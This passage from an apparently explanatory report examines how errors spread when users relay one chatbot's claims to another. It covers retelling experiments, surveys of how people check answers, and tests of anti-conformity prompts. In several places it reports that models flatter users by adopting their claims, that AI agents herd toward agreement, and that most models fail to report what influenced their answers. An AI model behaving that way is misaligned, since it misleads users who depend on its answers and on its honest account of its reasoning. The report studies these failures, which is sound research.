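In a second experiment, the same researchers measured confidence more carefully. They wrote ten versions of a short text on artificial sweeteners and weight, with the same content but different degrees of certainty. They described the idea as "speculative" in the most cautious version and as a "mathematical fact" in the most extreme. Each version went through 100 chains of 100 steps. A scoring system then rated how assertive the texts were, from 0 to 10.

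| Original wording | Rating at the start | Change after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The four more hedged versions | 2.4 to 4.1 | Up by 0.5 to 1.8 points |
| The five more confident versions | 5.8 to 7.2 | Down by 1.3 to 2.6 points |

All ten versions ended up close to 4.4. Retelling made cautious texts firmer, as we would expect if hedges get lost, but it made very confident texts less confident, and by a larger amount. A chatbot's false claim that starts as a flat assertion might therefore become more tentative as other AIs restate it.

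This convergence is harmful even when it tones down an exaggeration, because stated confidence protects against cascades only if it differs between strong and weak evidence. After 100 retellings, the five most confident texts averaged 4.5 and the rest 4.3, so a reader could hardly tell from the wording which had started as guesses and which as certainties.

The chains contained no users, and experiments on AI systems alone cannot show how often people leave out a hedge when they pass on a claim.

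Rewriting a message for a person can also change it more than passing it between AIs. A third experiment used social media posts about moving to a new job. After 100 steps, 96% of the anxious posts still sounded mainly anxious. When the researchers then asked the model to share the message with a human reader, the figure fell to 27%, and most of the other posts sounded hopeful. In a relay, every chatbot answer is written for a person, so this softening could happen at each step, not only at the end. It is unknown whether factual warnings would be softened too.

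### More credible, less informative

Ghafouri and Ferrara also showed the originals and the final versions to people, with about 200 readers for each type of text. Readers of the original library story answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the retold version.

Scores dropped because the retold story had lost details, not because people forgot them. Its readers scored 78% and 88% on two of the four questions, about the amount of money and the level of public support, which the story still included. They scored 2% and 1% on the other two, about new jobs and the councilman who voted no, which it had left out. Readers did notice a lack of detail, since they rated the retold story as less informative.

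Readers found the retold sweetener texts more credible than the originals. On a seven-point scale, credibility rose from 3.8 to 4.4 for a cautious version and from 3.4 to 4.3 for a confident version. Readers also thought the retold texts expressed a more appropriate level of confidence, but they were no more willing to use sweeteners.

Readers lost facts when the texts were about libraries and gained trust when they were about sweeteners, so these results don't show that retelling makes the same text both less accurate and more believable. The original sweetener texts were also deliberately awkward, with too many hedges or too much certainty, and a moderate version could easily seem more credible for that reason alone. The experiment didn't test whether retelling adds credibility to an ordinary, well-written answer.

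### Chains of different models

Each of those chains used a single model. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) also mixed models from different companies. They had small models from 2023 and 2024 translate news stories and other short texts from English into another language and back, up to 100 times.

Here the models invented facts as well as dropping them. One story began with a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds through Thai, the fine had gone to a bus. After 50, the bus had received compensation, and by round 100 the compensation had gone to a small car after a collision with a rock and an explosion. Each change was small enough to look like a reasonable reading of the previous version, and nobody compared it with the original.

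Adding a second company's model did not reliably help. In chains that went through French, Llama and Mistral together preserved slightly fewer facts than either did alone. In chains that went through Thai, the pair did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone. When the task was to rephrase English text, a mixture of Llama and Mistral lost more than either model alone, and adding Google's Gemma increased the loss further.

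The likely reason is that none of these models was asked to check anything. A second model can correct the first only if it has independent knowledge of the subject and uses it. A model that translates or rephrases works from its input without questioning it, so switching to a different model mostly adds that model's own mistakes. The same applies when a user asks another chatbot to "tidy up" or summarise an answer, whereas asking whether the answer is true prompts the chatbot to challenge it if it is wrong.

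These models were weak by current standards, and translating to and from Thai is much harder than passing on a sentence in English. Chains through French, German and Dutch lost facts far more slowly. The speed of the decay is therefore weak evidence of how quickly today's chatbots would lose facts.

### People and AI in the same chain

A relay also has a person at every step. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to including one. The researchers filled a five-by-five grid with statements on whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease, roughly half for and half against. Each participant was assigned a position, saw the statement already there and those at neighbouring positions, and picked the one the group would most likely agree with. The participant then revised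 it to fit the group's views better, and the revised version replaced the old statement at that position. This continued for eight rounds, with a different participant at each position every round.

The researchers ran one grid with 200 people, one with 100 people and 100 agents running xAI's Grok-4-Fast, and 21 with only Grok agents. Participants didn't know which statements came from an AI. Another model labelled each statement as for (1), against (−1) or neutral (0), and the researchers measured polarisation as the variance of those labels. The variance started close to 1 in each grid.

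| Who filled the grid | Number of grids | Final polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 | 0.45 |
| Grok only | 21 | 0.36 on average |
| People and Grok | 1 | 0.20 |

In the mixed grid, the statements denying a link between red meat and disease died out. Gaubert and colleagues suggest that an AI may help people find common ground, but they describe the results as preliminary. The uncertainty they report for the Grok average implies that individual Grok grids typically differed from it by about 0.3. The mixed and human results both lie well within that range, so one grid of each can't establish that mixing made any difference.

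The repeated Grok grids do support the conclusion that the question affected how far the agents converged. Final polarisation averaged 0.57 when the instructions asked for Grok's own opinion and 0.36 when they asked for the group's likely view. A user who asks a chatbot to reconcile two AI answers might likewise get more agreement than one who asks which answer is correct.

The style of the statements spread too. Grok's statements tended to cite bodies such as the World Health Organization and use technical terms, while people began theirs with phrases such as "I think". Statements in the mixed grid often mentioned studies but used everyday language. Nobody scored the statements for accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether errors also spread.

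An earlier experiment used the same kind of grid for fiction. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) asked 879 people and GPT-4o to pick a neighbour's story and elaborate on it, over 25 rounds. All the stories grew from one about a man named John who thinks he has lost his key, which his cat is playing with indoors. John, the cat and the key lasted to the end only in the grid made up entirely of people. GPT-4o soon dropped them and increasingly used words such as "celestial" and "dreams". The instructions asked for new ideas, so these changes were not errors, but they suggest that people may preserve the original material better than an AI does.

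People don't always preserve more, though. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), people and AI agents took turns planning, writing, reviewing and revising stories. People introduced more new ideas but also deleted more of the existing material, while the AI mostly paraphrased and expanded. Stories were more varied when people wrote them, but a later AI revision largely erased that variety. The effects of human planning and of a final human revision lasted. If the same is true of facts, a correction that a user adds in the middle of a chain may not survive the next AI's rewrite.

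None of these experiments has a person carrying factual claims from one AI system to another.

| Experiment | Do people pass the content on? | Different AI systems? | Factual content? | Does anyone have to judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi and colleagues | No | No | No, songs | Only as a matter of taste |
| Bajaj and colleagues | No | No | Loan applications | Yes |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara | No, they only read the result | No | Yes | No |
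| Mohamed and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gaubert and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No, only what the group would accept |
| Shiiku and colleagues | Yes | No | No, a story | No |

Adding a user who relays claims between the systems could change the result in either direction. Participants in the red meat experiment took part once, didn't know where a statement came from and couldn't open another browser tab. A user who relays a claim knows its source, sees both systems' answers and can look the claim up, so she can stop an error that a chain of AIs would pass along. But she can also tell the next system about each new agreement, which gives it a running count much like the one that led the AI agents to herd.

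## Surveys, chat logs and documented cases of relay

Surveys give a fairly good measure of how many people use several chatbots, which matters because someone who uses only one has few chances to relay a claim. They provide much less data on how many people take one system's answer to another, and the people who describe doing so usually can't tell whether the second system was right.

### People who use more than one chatbot

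The highest figure comes from a late-2025 survey of enthusiasts, which Awan, Munaf and Noor report in *Beyond Benchmarks: How Users Evaluate AI Chat Assistants* (unrelated to Jordanov's study of the same main title). Of the 170 active users who gave complete data, 82.4% had used two or more systems in the previous six months, and 52.9% had used three or more.

The researchers recruited a convenience sample (people who were easy to reach, not chosen at random) through professional networks and online communities, mostly Reddit forums about AI and productivity tools. About 80% of the respondents used AI chatbots daily, and 28% were software developers. People who read forums about AI are probably more likely than most to try a new chatbot, so the 82.4% doesn't apply to the general public. Some respondents may also have switched from one system to another during the six months without using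 both for the same question.

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and 49% said they use AI chatbots. Pew's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) gives the share who ever use each chatbot.

| Age | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot | Meta AI | Grok | Claude | Character.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 44% | 24% | 17% | 14% | 8% | 6% | 3% |
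| 18–29 | 61% | 30% | 17% | 14% | 9% | 10% | 7% |
| 30–49 | 55% | 34% | 22% | 17% | 10% | 9% | 3% |
| 50–64 | 37% | 20% | 19% | 13% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| 65 and over | 19% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

These figures don't directly show how many people use more than one chatbot. In the questionnaire, *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), Pew Research Center asked everyone about ChatGPT but only half the sample about each of the other six chatbots. No respondent answered about all seven, so nobody can count the full overlap.

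Still, if 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 24% use Gemini and only 49% use any chatbot, then at least 19% (44 + 24 − 49) must use both, or about two in five chatbot users. The true figure can't be above 24%, the share who use Gemini. Rounding and sampling error could move these limits by a few points, and the minimum assumes that everyone who named a chatbot had also said they used one.

The average is easier to calculate, because averages can be added even when different people answered different questions. The shares in the first row add up to 116%, or about 2.4 chatbots for each person who uses any. Awan and colleagues found an average of 2.8. The two lists of chatbots differ, and Pew's "ever use" is a looser test than active use in the past six months. Even so, ordinary users may have tried nearly as many systems as the enthusiasts.

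Neither survey measured relay, and a person can use Copilot at work and ChatGPT at home for years without asking both about the same thing. But many people have the opportunity to relay claims, and many ask chatbots the kinds of questions where a relayed error would matter. In Pew's survey, 86% of chatbot users use them to search for information, 42% to get medical advice and 27% to get news.

### How people check an answer

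*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports the most direct survey question. In a May 2025 YouGov survey, the researchers asked 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least once a month how often they took each of seven steps to verify an answer, including "compare responses from multiple AI chatbots".

Almost everyone checked answers at least occasionally, though 39 people never did. Another 14 always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online, reading the sources the chatbot gave, and seeing what other internet users had written. The two least common were comparing several chatbots and asking the chatbot how confident it was.

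The survey question about comparing chatbots also covers people who type the same question into two of them, which isn't a relay because the second chatbot doesn't see the first one's answer. So the share who relay claims to check them must be smaller still.

*Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, nearly all under 35 and most with higher education. Since 84.9% used ChatGPT and 57.9% used Meta AI, at least 43% must have used both. Of all respondents, 84.6% said they checked AI answers against another source. Google was the most common choice (64.5%), followed by academic or other authoritative databases (24.1%) and Wikipedia (13.9%). *Alignment Debt* gives no figure for checking with another AI.

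People who had complained about wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources were more likely to check (91.5%, compared with 80.8% of the others). Most of those who checked used a single source. If that source is a second chatbot that has seen the first one's answer, and both make the same mistake, the user has no other source to compare them with.

People differ a lot in what they count as checking. In a survey by the security company F-Secure (2026), 35.5% of chatbot users said they rarely or never check answers, although 89.5% thought checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility. This is compatible with the YouGov result, because someone who looks something up once a month could answer "some of the time" in YouGov's survey and "rarely" in F-Secure's.

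Students who check an AI's answer often do so by asking the same model again. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) analysed comments about how students recognise AI errors, and 46% mentioned verification. Of those, 70% described using other sources, such as lecture slides, and 30% described returning to the same model to repeat the question, ask for a source or ask how sure it was. One student took changing answers as a sign that the model was guessing. That is a reasonable warning sign, but a consistent answer isn't necessarily right. In Ding's test of GPT-4.1, answers that stayed the same were wrong almost as often as the rest.

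### When a search is also a relay

These surveys treat looking something up online and asking another AI as separate activities, but someone using a search engine may now be doing both. In Pew's February survey, 60% of US adults said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results.

Suppose the user in the opening example distrusts Grok's claim and types "Mamdani not mayor of New York" into a search engine. If she reads only the AI summary, she has relayed the claim to a second AI system without opening a chatbot. She would probably say in a survey that she had looked it up. The number of people who check one AI with another could therefore be much higher than the number who report doing so.

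A search has one advantage over a chat window, because the page also lists links. The first may be the city's own website, which she can see without trusting the summary. The protection this gives depends on whether people read past the summary, which Pew's question doesn't cover.

### Which answers people decide to check

In the YouGov survey, 58.5% of respondents said they checked that the information was right for their own use, and 52.2% said they did so before sharing it with others. Respondents were evenly balanced on whether they check only when something seems obviously false, averaging 3.1 on a five-point scale.

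People who check only the answers that look wrong can miss errors, because a wrong answer may look as plausible as a correct one. The same researchers showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some of the answers were badly wrong. One recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug five times higher than the correct one. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of wrong answers at 3.63 on average and correct ones at 3.78.

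The three topics were probably unfamiliar to many participants, and people may judge answers better in a field they know. But people often ask chatbots about unfamiliar topics, where the answers they relay may be nearly as accurate as the ones they accept. This would help the second system, which gains more from seeing accurate claims, but it would be bad for the user because the second system would never check most of the first system's errors.

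A chatbot's stated confidence may affect whether users relay a claim more than its accuracy does. The researchers interviewed eight people before the survey, and several said they would use a confidence label to decide how much to check for themselves. One assumed that a confident system had already "double-checked". If many people think this way, they will mostly relay hedged claims and accept unhedged ones without checking. A careless paraphrase also changes hedged claims the most.

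### People who take one AI's answer to another

Interviews show relay more clearly than surveys do, but they cover very few people. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of people who use several AI models, four participants switched between systems to verify answers when they needed reliable information. They usually took the first output to only one other model to confirm the main claims.

One participant carried claims from ChatGPT to Gemini and back. The participant described the first step as "I paste ChatGPT's output into Gemini and ask it to find supporting evidence". In the second step, the participant asked ChatGPT whether the claim was valid.

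Pasting the whole output is a good start, and asking for evidence can also help because the user can open a link. But the user asks only for supporting evidence, so Gemini can comply by returning the best available support for a false claim without judging whether the claim is true. Kawada and Kellis's models often used proposals that they rejected when asked to judge them, and a request for supporting evidence could lead to the same failure.

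Returning to ChatGPT adds another problem, because it has to assess its own claim alongside extra evidence that Gemini collected to support it. If the participant went back to the original conversation, ChatGPT's first answer was still there as its own earlier message. Most of the models Wang and Koch tested adopted a position more readily when told it was their own than when told it was another AI's. ChatGPT could still detect that Gemini's evidence doesn't support the claim, or that Gemini found hardly any. But if it endorses the claim, the user has three AI responses in a row that favour it, and nobody has asked for evidence against it.

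Participants also relayed text for reasons other than checking. Five of them, including some who cross-checked answers, split a task into stages and gave each stage to the model they considered best at it, such as one for ideas, another for drafting and a third for polishing. If the first model makes a false claim, the next model receives it as material to improve. In the translation and rephrasing chains described earlier, models told only to rewrite a text repeated its errors and added their own. Surveys about verification don't capture this kind of relay, because the user isn't trying to verify anything.

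One participant stayed with Gemini for questions about hobbies because its memory already included the participant's love of birds, which a new model would have lacked. A chatbot's memory of its user may therefore discourage relay, even though opening another chatbot takes only a few seconds.

### Legal advice on Reddit

Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, come closest to counting real cases. They searched six Reddit forums, three about law and three about AI tools, for posts from January 2023 to January 2026. A language model picked out posts in which people described using AI for their own legal problems, and two of the researchers reviewed its choices, leaving 153 accounts.

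In 15 of them (9.8%), the writer had compared the outputs of several models. Some cross-checked ChatGPT against Gemini, and one described making the models "argue with each other" to expose mistakes and gaps. The count combines asking several models in parallel, which is close to getting a blind second opinion, with making them argue, which requires the user to carry each model's claims to the other.

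Only 17.3% of the accounts, or about 27, mentioned an independent check with another model, an authoritative legal source or a professional. So more than half of the people who reported a check had used another AI for it. In the YouGov survey, by contrast, comparing chatbots was near the bottom of the list. One likely reason for the difference is that asking a second chatbot is free, unlike consulting a lawyer. Another is that half of the forums were about AI tools, and their readers probably use more of these tools than most people do.

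People may have checked more than their accounts show, since they don't mention everything they did. Owens and colleagues therefore treat their figure as a minimum.

These posts show less clearly whether the comparisons worked. Among accounts with a clear outcome, good results outnumbered bad ones by roughly 20 to 1, but a good result doesn't mean the advice was correct. One landlord waived a fee minutes after receiving a letter written in a lawyer's style. A landlord might do that even if the letter was wrong about the law, and the tenant would then have no reason to look for mistakes.

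A few accounts describe clear errors. A lawyer reported that GPT-4 had made up nine of the ten case citations in a motion, and another user nearly failed to serve a defendant because an AI had invented a court's address. Owens and colleagues mention no second AI in either case. A second system could have checked the citations and the address by looking them up, but it could also have accepted them if the user had only asked it to improve the document.

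Users may relay AI claims less often in subjects where they can check answers themselves. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 100 students at Boston University, which gave them free access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google through a single website. Students therefore always had a second AI available, but when asked at the end of the spring 2026 semester how they checked AI answers, they most often said they solved the problem again themselves (about 30%). Others followed the AI's steps (26%) or consulted course materials (16%) or online sources (14%).

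### What chat logs can show

Surveys depend on what people remember and choose to report. Chat logs could show what they typed, but no study appears to have used them to count relays.

The best-known collection, WildChat, came from a website that gave users free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to let researchers collect their conversations. Its largest public release covers April 2023 to July 2025. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) points out that WildChat users chatted with one model at a time. The log doesn't show whether a user took an answer to Gemini. An answer brought from Gemini appears as part of the user's message, with no sign of its origin unless the user mentioned it.

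Other collections cover more systems. *ShareChat* (2025) contains real conversations from several chatbots, and the older LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations with 25 models. These make it easier to compare how different systems respond to relayed claims. But to follow a claim from one system to another, a researcher would also need to know which conversations belong to the same person. WildChat partly meets this need because it stores a scrambled version of each user's internet address. A researcher could check whether an answer from one OpenAI model reappears in a message sent from the same address to another OpenAI model.

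Without such a match, researchers could look for relays in two obvious ways. One is to search users' messages for phrases such as "Gemini says" or "ChatGPT told me". This misses users who present the claim as their own belief, and it picks up people who are only discussing chatbots. The other is to run software that detects AI-written text, which could find unlabelled quotations but would miss paraphrases and flag essays that users had pasted in for editing.

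False alarms would be a serious problem if relays are rare. Suppose 5,000 of a million conversations contain a relay, and the software finds 80% of them, or 4,000. If it wrongly flags 1% of the other 995,000, that adds 9,950 false alarms, and only 29% of the flagged conversations contain a relay. Someone would have to read a sample of the flagged conversations before reporting a count. Even then, the share of conversations containing a relay wouldn't show what share of people relay claims, since one person might relay fifty a day.

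Logs would be more valuable for measuring what the second system does. A researcher could take a real message that contains a relayed claim, note the reply, and then ask the same model the underlying question without the claim. Repeating this for a few hundred messages whose claims can be fact-checked would measure resistance and receptivity for claims that users chose to relay, in their own words.

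### Relay by a person and spread through web pages

A false claim can also pass from one AI to another without any user relaying it to the second. Suppose someone posts Grok's claim about Mamdani on a forum, and another chatbot finds the post in a web search and repeats it.

The two routes can look identical in a news story about chatbots repeating each other's mistakes, but in a relay, the claim arrives in the user's message, and the error reaches only one conversation unless she shares the result. On the web, the claim arrives as a search result, which looks like an independent source, and it can reach everyone who asks about the subject until someone corrects or removes the page. The user in a relay can also tell the second system that the claim came from Grok, while a web page may have already lost that information.

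When users relay an AI's claims to people, the claims can also reach another AI. In about 30 of the threads that Owens and colleagues studied, people posted AI-generated legal advice on Reddit and asked for comments before acting on it. This can work well. In the legal forums, 66% of the replies discussed the substance of the problem, compared with only 11% in the AI forums, where a third were off topic. But the threads are public, and a chatbot that later finds one could repeat the AI's advice without any corrections from the replies.

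Someone needs to see the second system's conversation to tell the routes apart in a reported case. The claim was relayed if it first appears in the user's message, and it came through the web if it first appears in a page that the system cites.

### Why public cases give a distorted picture

None of the accounts above comes from a court record. In court, an opponent and a judge have reasons to test every citation, so a case can establish that a claim was false, which interviews and forum posts usually can't. The record still may not show why a second AI failed to catch the false claim, because that depends on the exact wording of the request and on what the AI would have said without seeing the claim.

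Court cases and news reports also overrepresent relays in which the second system approved an error, since those errors may end up in court. When the second system corrects an error, the user fixes her document or closes the window, and nobody hears about it.

The earlier example of 1,000 questions shows how misleading this can be. The first system made 200 errors. When users relayed these to the second system, it disagreed with 112 and endorsed 88. Suppose eight of the endorsed errors lead to a court case or a news story, and no other errors do. The public record then contains eight failures and no successes, even though the second system disagreed with more errors than it endorsed.

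The record also leaves out most of the failures. In this example, the other 80 endorsed errors never become public, and many users would never discover them. Legal cases are likely to be overrepresented, because few other fields have an opponent who is paid to look for mistakes. Elsewhere, a user might follow or forget a false dose or date that two chatbots agreed on. The number of lawyers caught this way is therefore weak evidence of whether relay is riskier in law than in medicine.

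Stories people volunteer can be skewed the opposite way. Owens and colleagues warn that Reddit users may be more likely to post about successful or unusual cases, which could partly explain why good outcomes were so common. Someone who lost a case after trusting two chatbots may not want to write about it.

A fair estimate would have to start with relays and then look for errors in them. Researchers could ask several hundred chatbot users to save every conversation for a month, then have experts check the claims users took from one AI to another. This would count errors that were quietly corrected as well as failures.

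## Tests of ways to stop errors spreading

Developers can try to make the second system harder to mislead, and users can change what they show it. Researchers have tested the first approach far more. Their main finding is that a model that rejects more false claims usually rejects more correct ones too.

### Instructions to stand firm

Zafar Hussain and Kristoffer Nielbo, in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, gave 23 downloadable models questions along with the answers of four other AI assistants. The four all backed a wrong answer if the model had been right alone, and the correct answer if it had been wrong. The researchers then tried six ways of reducing conformity:

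- Devil's advocate: one of the four assistants backs a different wrong answer.
- Question distillation: the model should focus on the question and ignore how the others framed their answers.
- Empowered persona: the model is a "confident, independent expert".
- Anchored reconsideration: the model should change its answer only for a specific reason.
- Reflection: the model should reconsider the question "on its own merits".
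- Reasoning first: the model should work through the question step by step before answering.

The table gives average results on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam. The last column is the break-even ratio used earlier, which is the share of correct answers lost divided by the share of wrong answers fixed. A lower ratio is better.

| Method | Resistance | Receptivity | Lost ÷ fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
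| None | 74.9% | 59.6% | 0.42 |
| Devil's advocate | 76.4% | 55.9% | 0.42 |
| Question distillation | 80.0% | 53.8% | 0.37 |
| Empowered persona | 79.4% | 50.1% | 0.41 |
| Anchored reconsideration | 79.8% | 48.9% | 0.41 |
| Reflection | 82.8% | 44.3% | 0.39 |
| Reasoning first | 77.5% | 61.8% | 0.36 |

The first five methods, which all required an immediate answer, raised resistance and lowered receptivity. On a graph, their averages lie close to a single downward-sloping line, which Hussain and Nielbo call a frontier. Wording still matters a little, since question distillation raised resistance as much as anchored reconsideration but lowered receptivity only about half as much. But the last column hardly changes, so these methods mostly make a model less influenced by other answers, whether right or wrong.

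That can leave the second system less accurate than it would be without Reflection. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, each system is right on 160 that the other would get wrong. If a single relayed claim had the same effect as these four assistants, the second system would fix 95 of its mistakes and lose 40 correct answers, a net gain of 55. With Reflection, it would fix 71 and lose 28, a net gain of 43. For a second system that is right 80% of the time, Reflection helps only if the first system is right less than about 67% of the time.

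Reasoning first did better on the 20 subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics, physics and accounting. Resistance rose from 71% to 78% and receptivity from 63% to 73%. At these rates, a second system that is right 80% of the time could benefit from a first system that is right at least 55% of the time, down from 65%. On the 37 subjects that depend mainly on memory, neither rate clearly changed. The researchers sorted the subjects after noticing a pattern in the results, but someone who saw only their sorting rule put 56 of the 57 subjects in the same groups.

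Qu and colleagues found no such gain in their four small models. When six peers gave a wrong answer, step-by-step reasoning cut the share of correct answers that the models gave up from 64% to 37%. But it also cut the share of wrong answers that they fixed when six peers were right, from 53% to 33%. Asking the models to reflect and then revise had nearly the same effect. Each model's first answer and reasoning stayed in the conversation, which may have led it to repeat its early mistakes. Hussain and Nielbo's models answered only once, after seeing the others' answers. The two studies also used different models and questions, so this explanation is uncertain.

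### Less sycophantic or more stubborn

Shapira and colleagues tested whether attempts to reduce models' sycophancy toward users also affect how the models treat better sources. They wrote two system prompts against sycophancy, both of which mentioned only the user. One began "Try to avoid being overly agreeable". On two small downloadable models, they also tried activation steering, which makes a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activity. They chose the adjustment to favour the correct answer over the user's suggestion.

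The mitigations made models adopt fewer claims from users, and also fewer from sources described as reliable. The two drops had a correlation of 0.87 in the four frontier models and 0.90 in the two small ones. These correlations don't show that the drops were equally large, and the adoption rates include both false and correct claims.

The researchers' experiment on removing weights does separate errors from corrections. After they set 1,000 of Llama 3.1 8B's weights to zero, a user's wrong claim typically multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about 40, down from 270. When the model had been wrong and the user suggested the correct answer, the multiplier fell from about 370 to 19, so the change reduced the influence of corrections even more than that of errors. In Qwen2.5 7B, it reduced the influence of errors slightly more.

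A lower sycophancy score can mean that a model is less likely to change its answers even when they're wrong. Reflection reduced the share of correct answers the model gave up from 25% to 17%, but it also reduced the share of mistakes the model corrected from 60% to 44%. Many sycophancy tests present a model with only false claims, so they would show only the first change. In a relay, a second system that rarely changes its answers may reject a correct claim, and the user may take that as evidence against the first system.

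The prompts could also lower accuracy when nobody was making a claim. With the prompt about agreeableness, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to users 22% of the time instead of 57%, but its accuracy on MMLU fell from 57% to 36%. The prompt also helped little when the user argued for the wrong answer, since the model still gave in 79% of the time, compared with 90% without it.

### Asking a model what swayed it

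If a chatbot can't avoid being swayed, it could at least tell the user when it was. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. They added a hesitant suggestion to each question, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure," and asked the model to end with a line naming any information its answer depended on, or "none".

To test whether the suggestion mattered, the researchers asked the model the same question four times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it, but at most once in the four tries without it.

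| Model | Named the suggestion when it was influential | Named it when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| Qwen3 8B before training | 6% | 1% |
| Qwen3 8B after training | 68% | 10% |

Nine of the eleven frontier models reported the suggestion's influence in at most 31% of the cases where it existed. GPT-5 mini did so more often, but it named the suggestion almost as often when the suggestion had made no difference, so its reports are weak evidence of influence.

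Zhou and colleagues then trained four small downloadable models to report influence more accurately. They let each model answer, measured whether the information had affected its answer, and corrected only the final line to match that measurement. This is counterfactual training, because the correct line depends on what the model would have answered without the information. The training examples covered users' suggestions, retrieved passages, tool results and other AIs' answers.

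Zhou and colleagues tested only downloadable models on claims from another AI. Before training, Qwen3 8B named the other AI's answer as an influence in 16% of the cases where it was influential. Qwen3 14B did so in 91%, but also in 28% of the cases where it wasn't. The researchers scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of influential and non-influential cases that a model reports correctly, on which chance is 50%. Training raised the score from 56% to 81% for Qwen3 8B and from 81% to 92% for Qwen3 14B.

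The models did much worse when another AI's answer competed with a different answer tagged as verified. Even after training, the two Qwen models named the AI's answer in only 8% to 9% of the cases where it had influenced them. A user who mentions several sources at once may therefore still get a misleading report.

The training also changed what models reported rather than how often they were misled. Wrong suggestions overturned 19% of Qwen3 8B's correct answers before training and 18% afterwards. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether people would use the reports.

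A user can get better information by asking the same question again without the claim. According to Zhou and colleagues, one such answer identifies whether the claim influenced the AI's answer with a balanced accuracy of about 97%. That figure is somewhat inflated because the answer was one of the four they used to define influence.

### Asking blind

Asking the model to ignore the claim is a poor substitute for starting a new conversation. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The descriptions included the person's race and gender, and they compared each answer with the one the model gave without those details.

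| What GPT-4.1 saw | Average distance from its blind answer, in log odds |
|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no further instruction | 3.9 |
| The same, with an instruction to ignore them | 4.6 |
| The same, with a request to answer as if it didn't know them | 9.2 |
| The same, plus a version without them and a request to consider only that version | 7.3 |

All three requests moved the model further from its blind answer, although some reduced its average bias towards particular groups. If the same is true of relayed claims, "forget what Grok said" could also distort the second system's answer. A new conversation avoids the problem because it doesn't contain the claim.

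In a second experiment, the models had to take sides in 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning. GPT-4.1 favoured whichever side the user called "mine", by 9.3 in log odds. When Christian and Mazor told it not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected and favoured the other side by 5.9.

The researchers then showed the model a verdict from a copy that didn't know which side was the user's. This brought its answers much closer to the blind ones, but GPT-4.1 still followed the verdict more often when it favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). So some bias returns if a chatbot that knows the user's view gives the final answer. A user can avoid this by reading the blind answer directly instead of pasting it back into the original conversation.

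These decisions and disputes had no known correct answers, so Christian and Mazor measured bias rather than accuracy. For factual questions, the closest test is the earlier debate experiment, in which voting without discussion usually beat debate. That experiment used copies of one model, so it didn't test whether users end up with fewer errors when a different company's chatbot answers without seeing the first chatbot's claim than when they relay the claim to it.

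### Hiding the source

Choi, Zhu and Li, who ran that debate experiment, have also tested what happens when models don't know whose answer is whose. In *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025), they showed each copy of a model its own previous answer and one from another copy. In the normal version, the prompt labelled whose answer was whose. When the two answers differed, Qwen2.5 32B adopted the other copy's answer more often than it kept its own, by 61 percentage points on MMLU. Without labels, the gap was 2 points.

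They explain the result by extending their urn model. Let *b* be the number of balls the urn already holds for an answer, and *w* the number the copy adds after seeing that answer again. The gap between adopting the other copy's answer and keeping its own is then

(*b*_other − *b*_own + *w*_other − *w*_own) / total number of balls

Suppose the urn starts with six balls for the copy's own answer and two for the other's, and the copy adds one for its own and nine for the other's. The other answer now leads by 11 to 7, a gap of 22 percentage points, even though the copy initially believed its own answer more. Without labels, the copy can't favour either source. If it adds one ball for each answer to the same starting urn, its own answer leads by 7 to 3.

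Equal treatment was reasonable in this experiment because the copies were equally capable. When claims come from chatbots of different quality, or from a chatbot and an official record, hiding the source removes useful information.

A user also can't hide the source just by deleting "Grok says", because the claim then looks like her own belief, and most of the models Wang and Koch tested gave a user's belief more weight than another AI's position. To reproduce what Choi and colleagues did, she would have to get the second AI's answer before it sees Grok's, then show it both answers side by side without saying where either came from.

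### Passing on evidence and checking a record

Herding theory gives a good reason to pass on evidence instead of a conclusion, but the experiments on models that see other models' answers showed that a bad argument can also persuade.

An empty reason has a much smaller effect. Hussain and Nielbo added "It aligns with the standard interpretation" to the four assistants' wrong answers, which raised the rate at which models adopted those answers from 22.8% to 24.9%. Claims of absolute certainty lowered it to 18.6%. Neither addition gave the models evidence they could check, such as a quoted rule or a page of working, so the case for passing on checkable evidence without a conclusion still rests mainly on theory.

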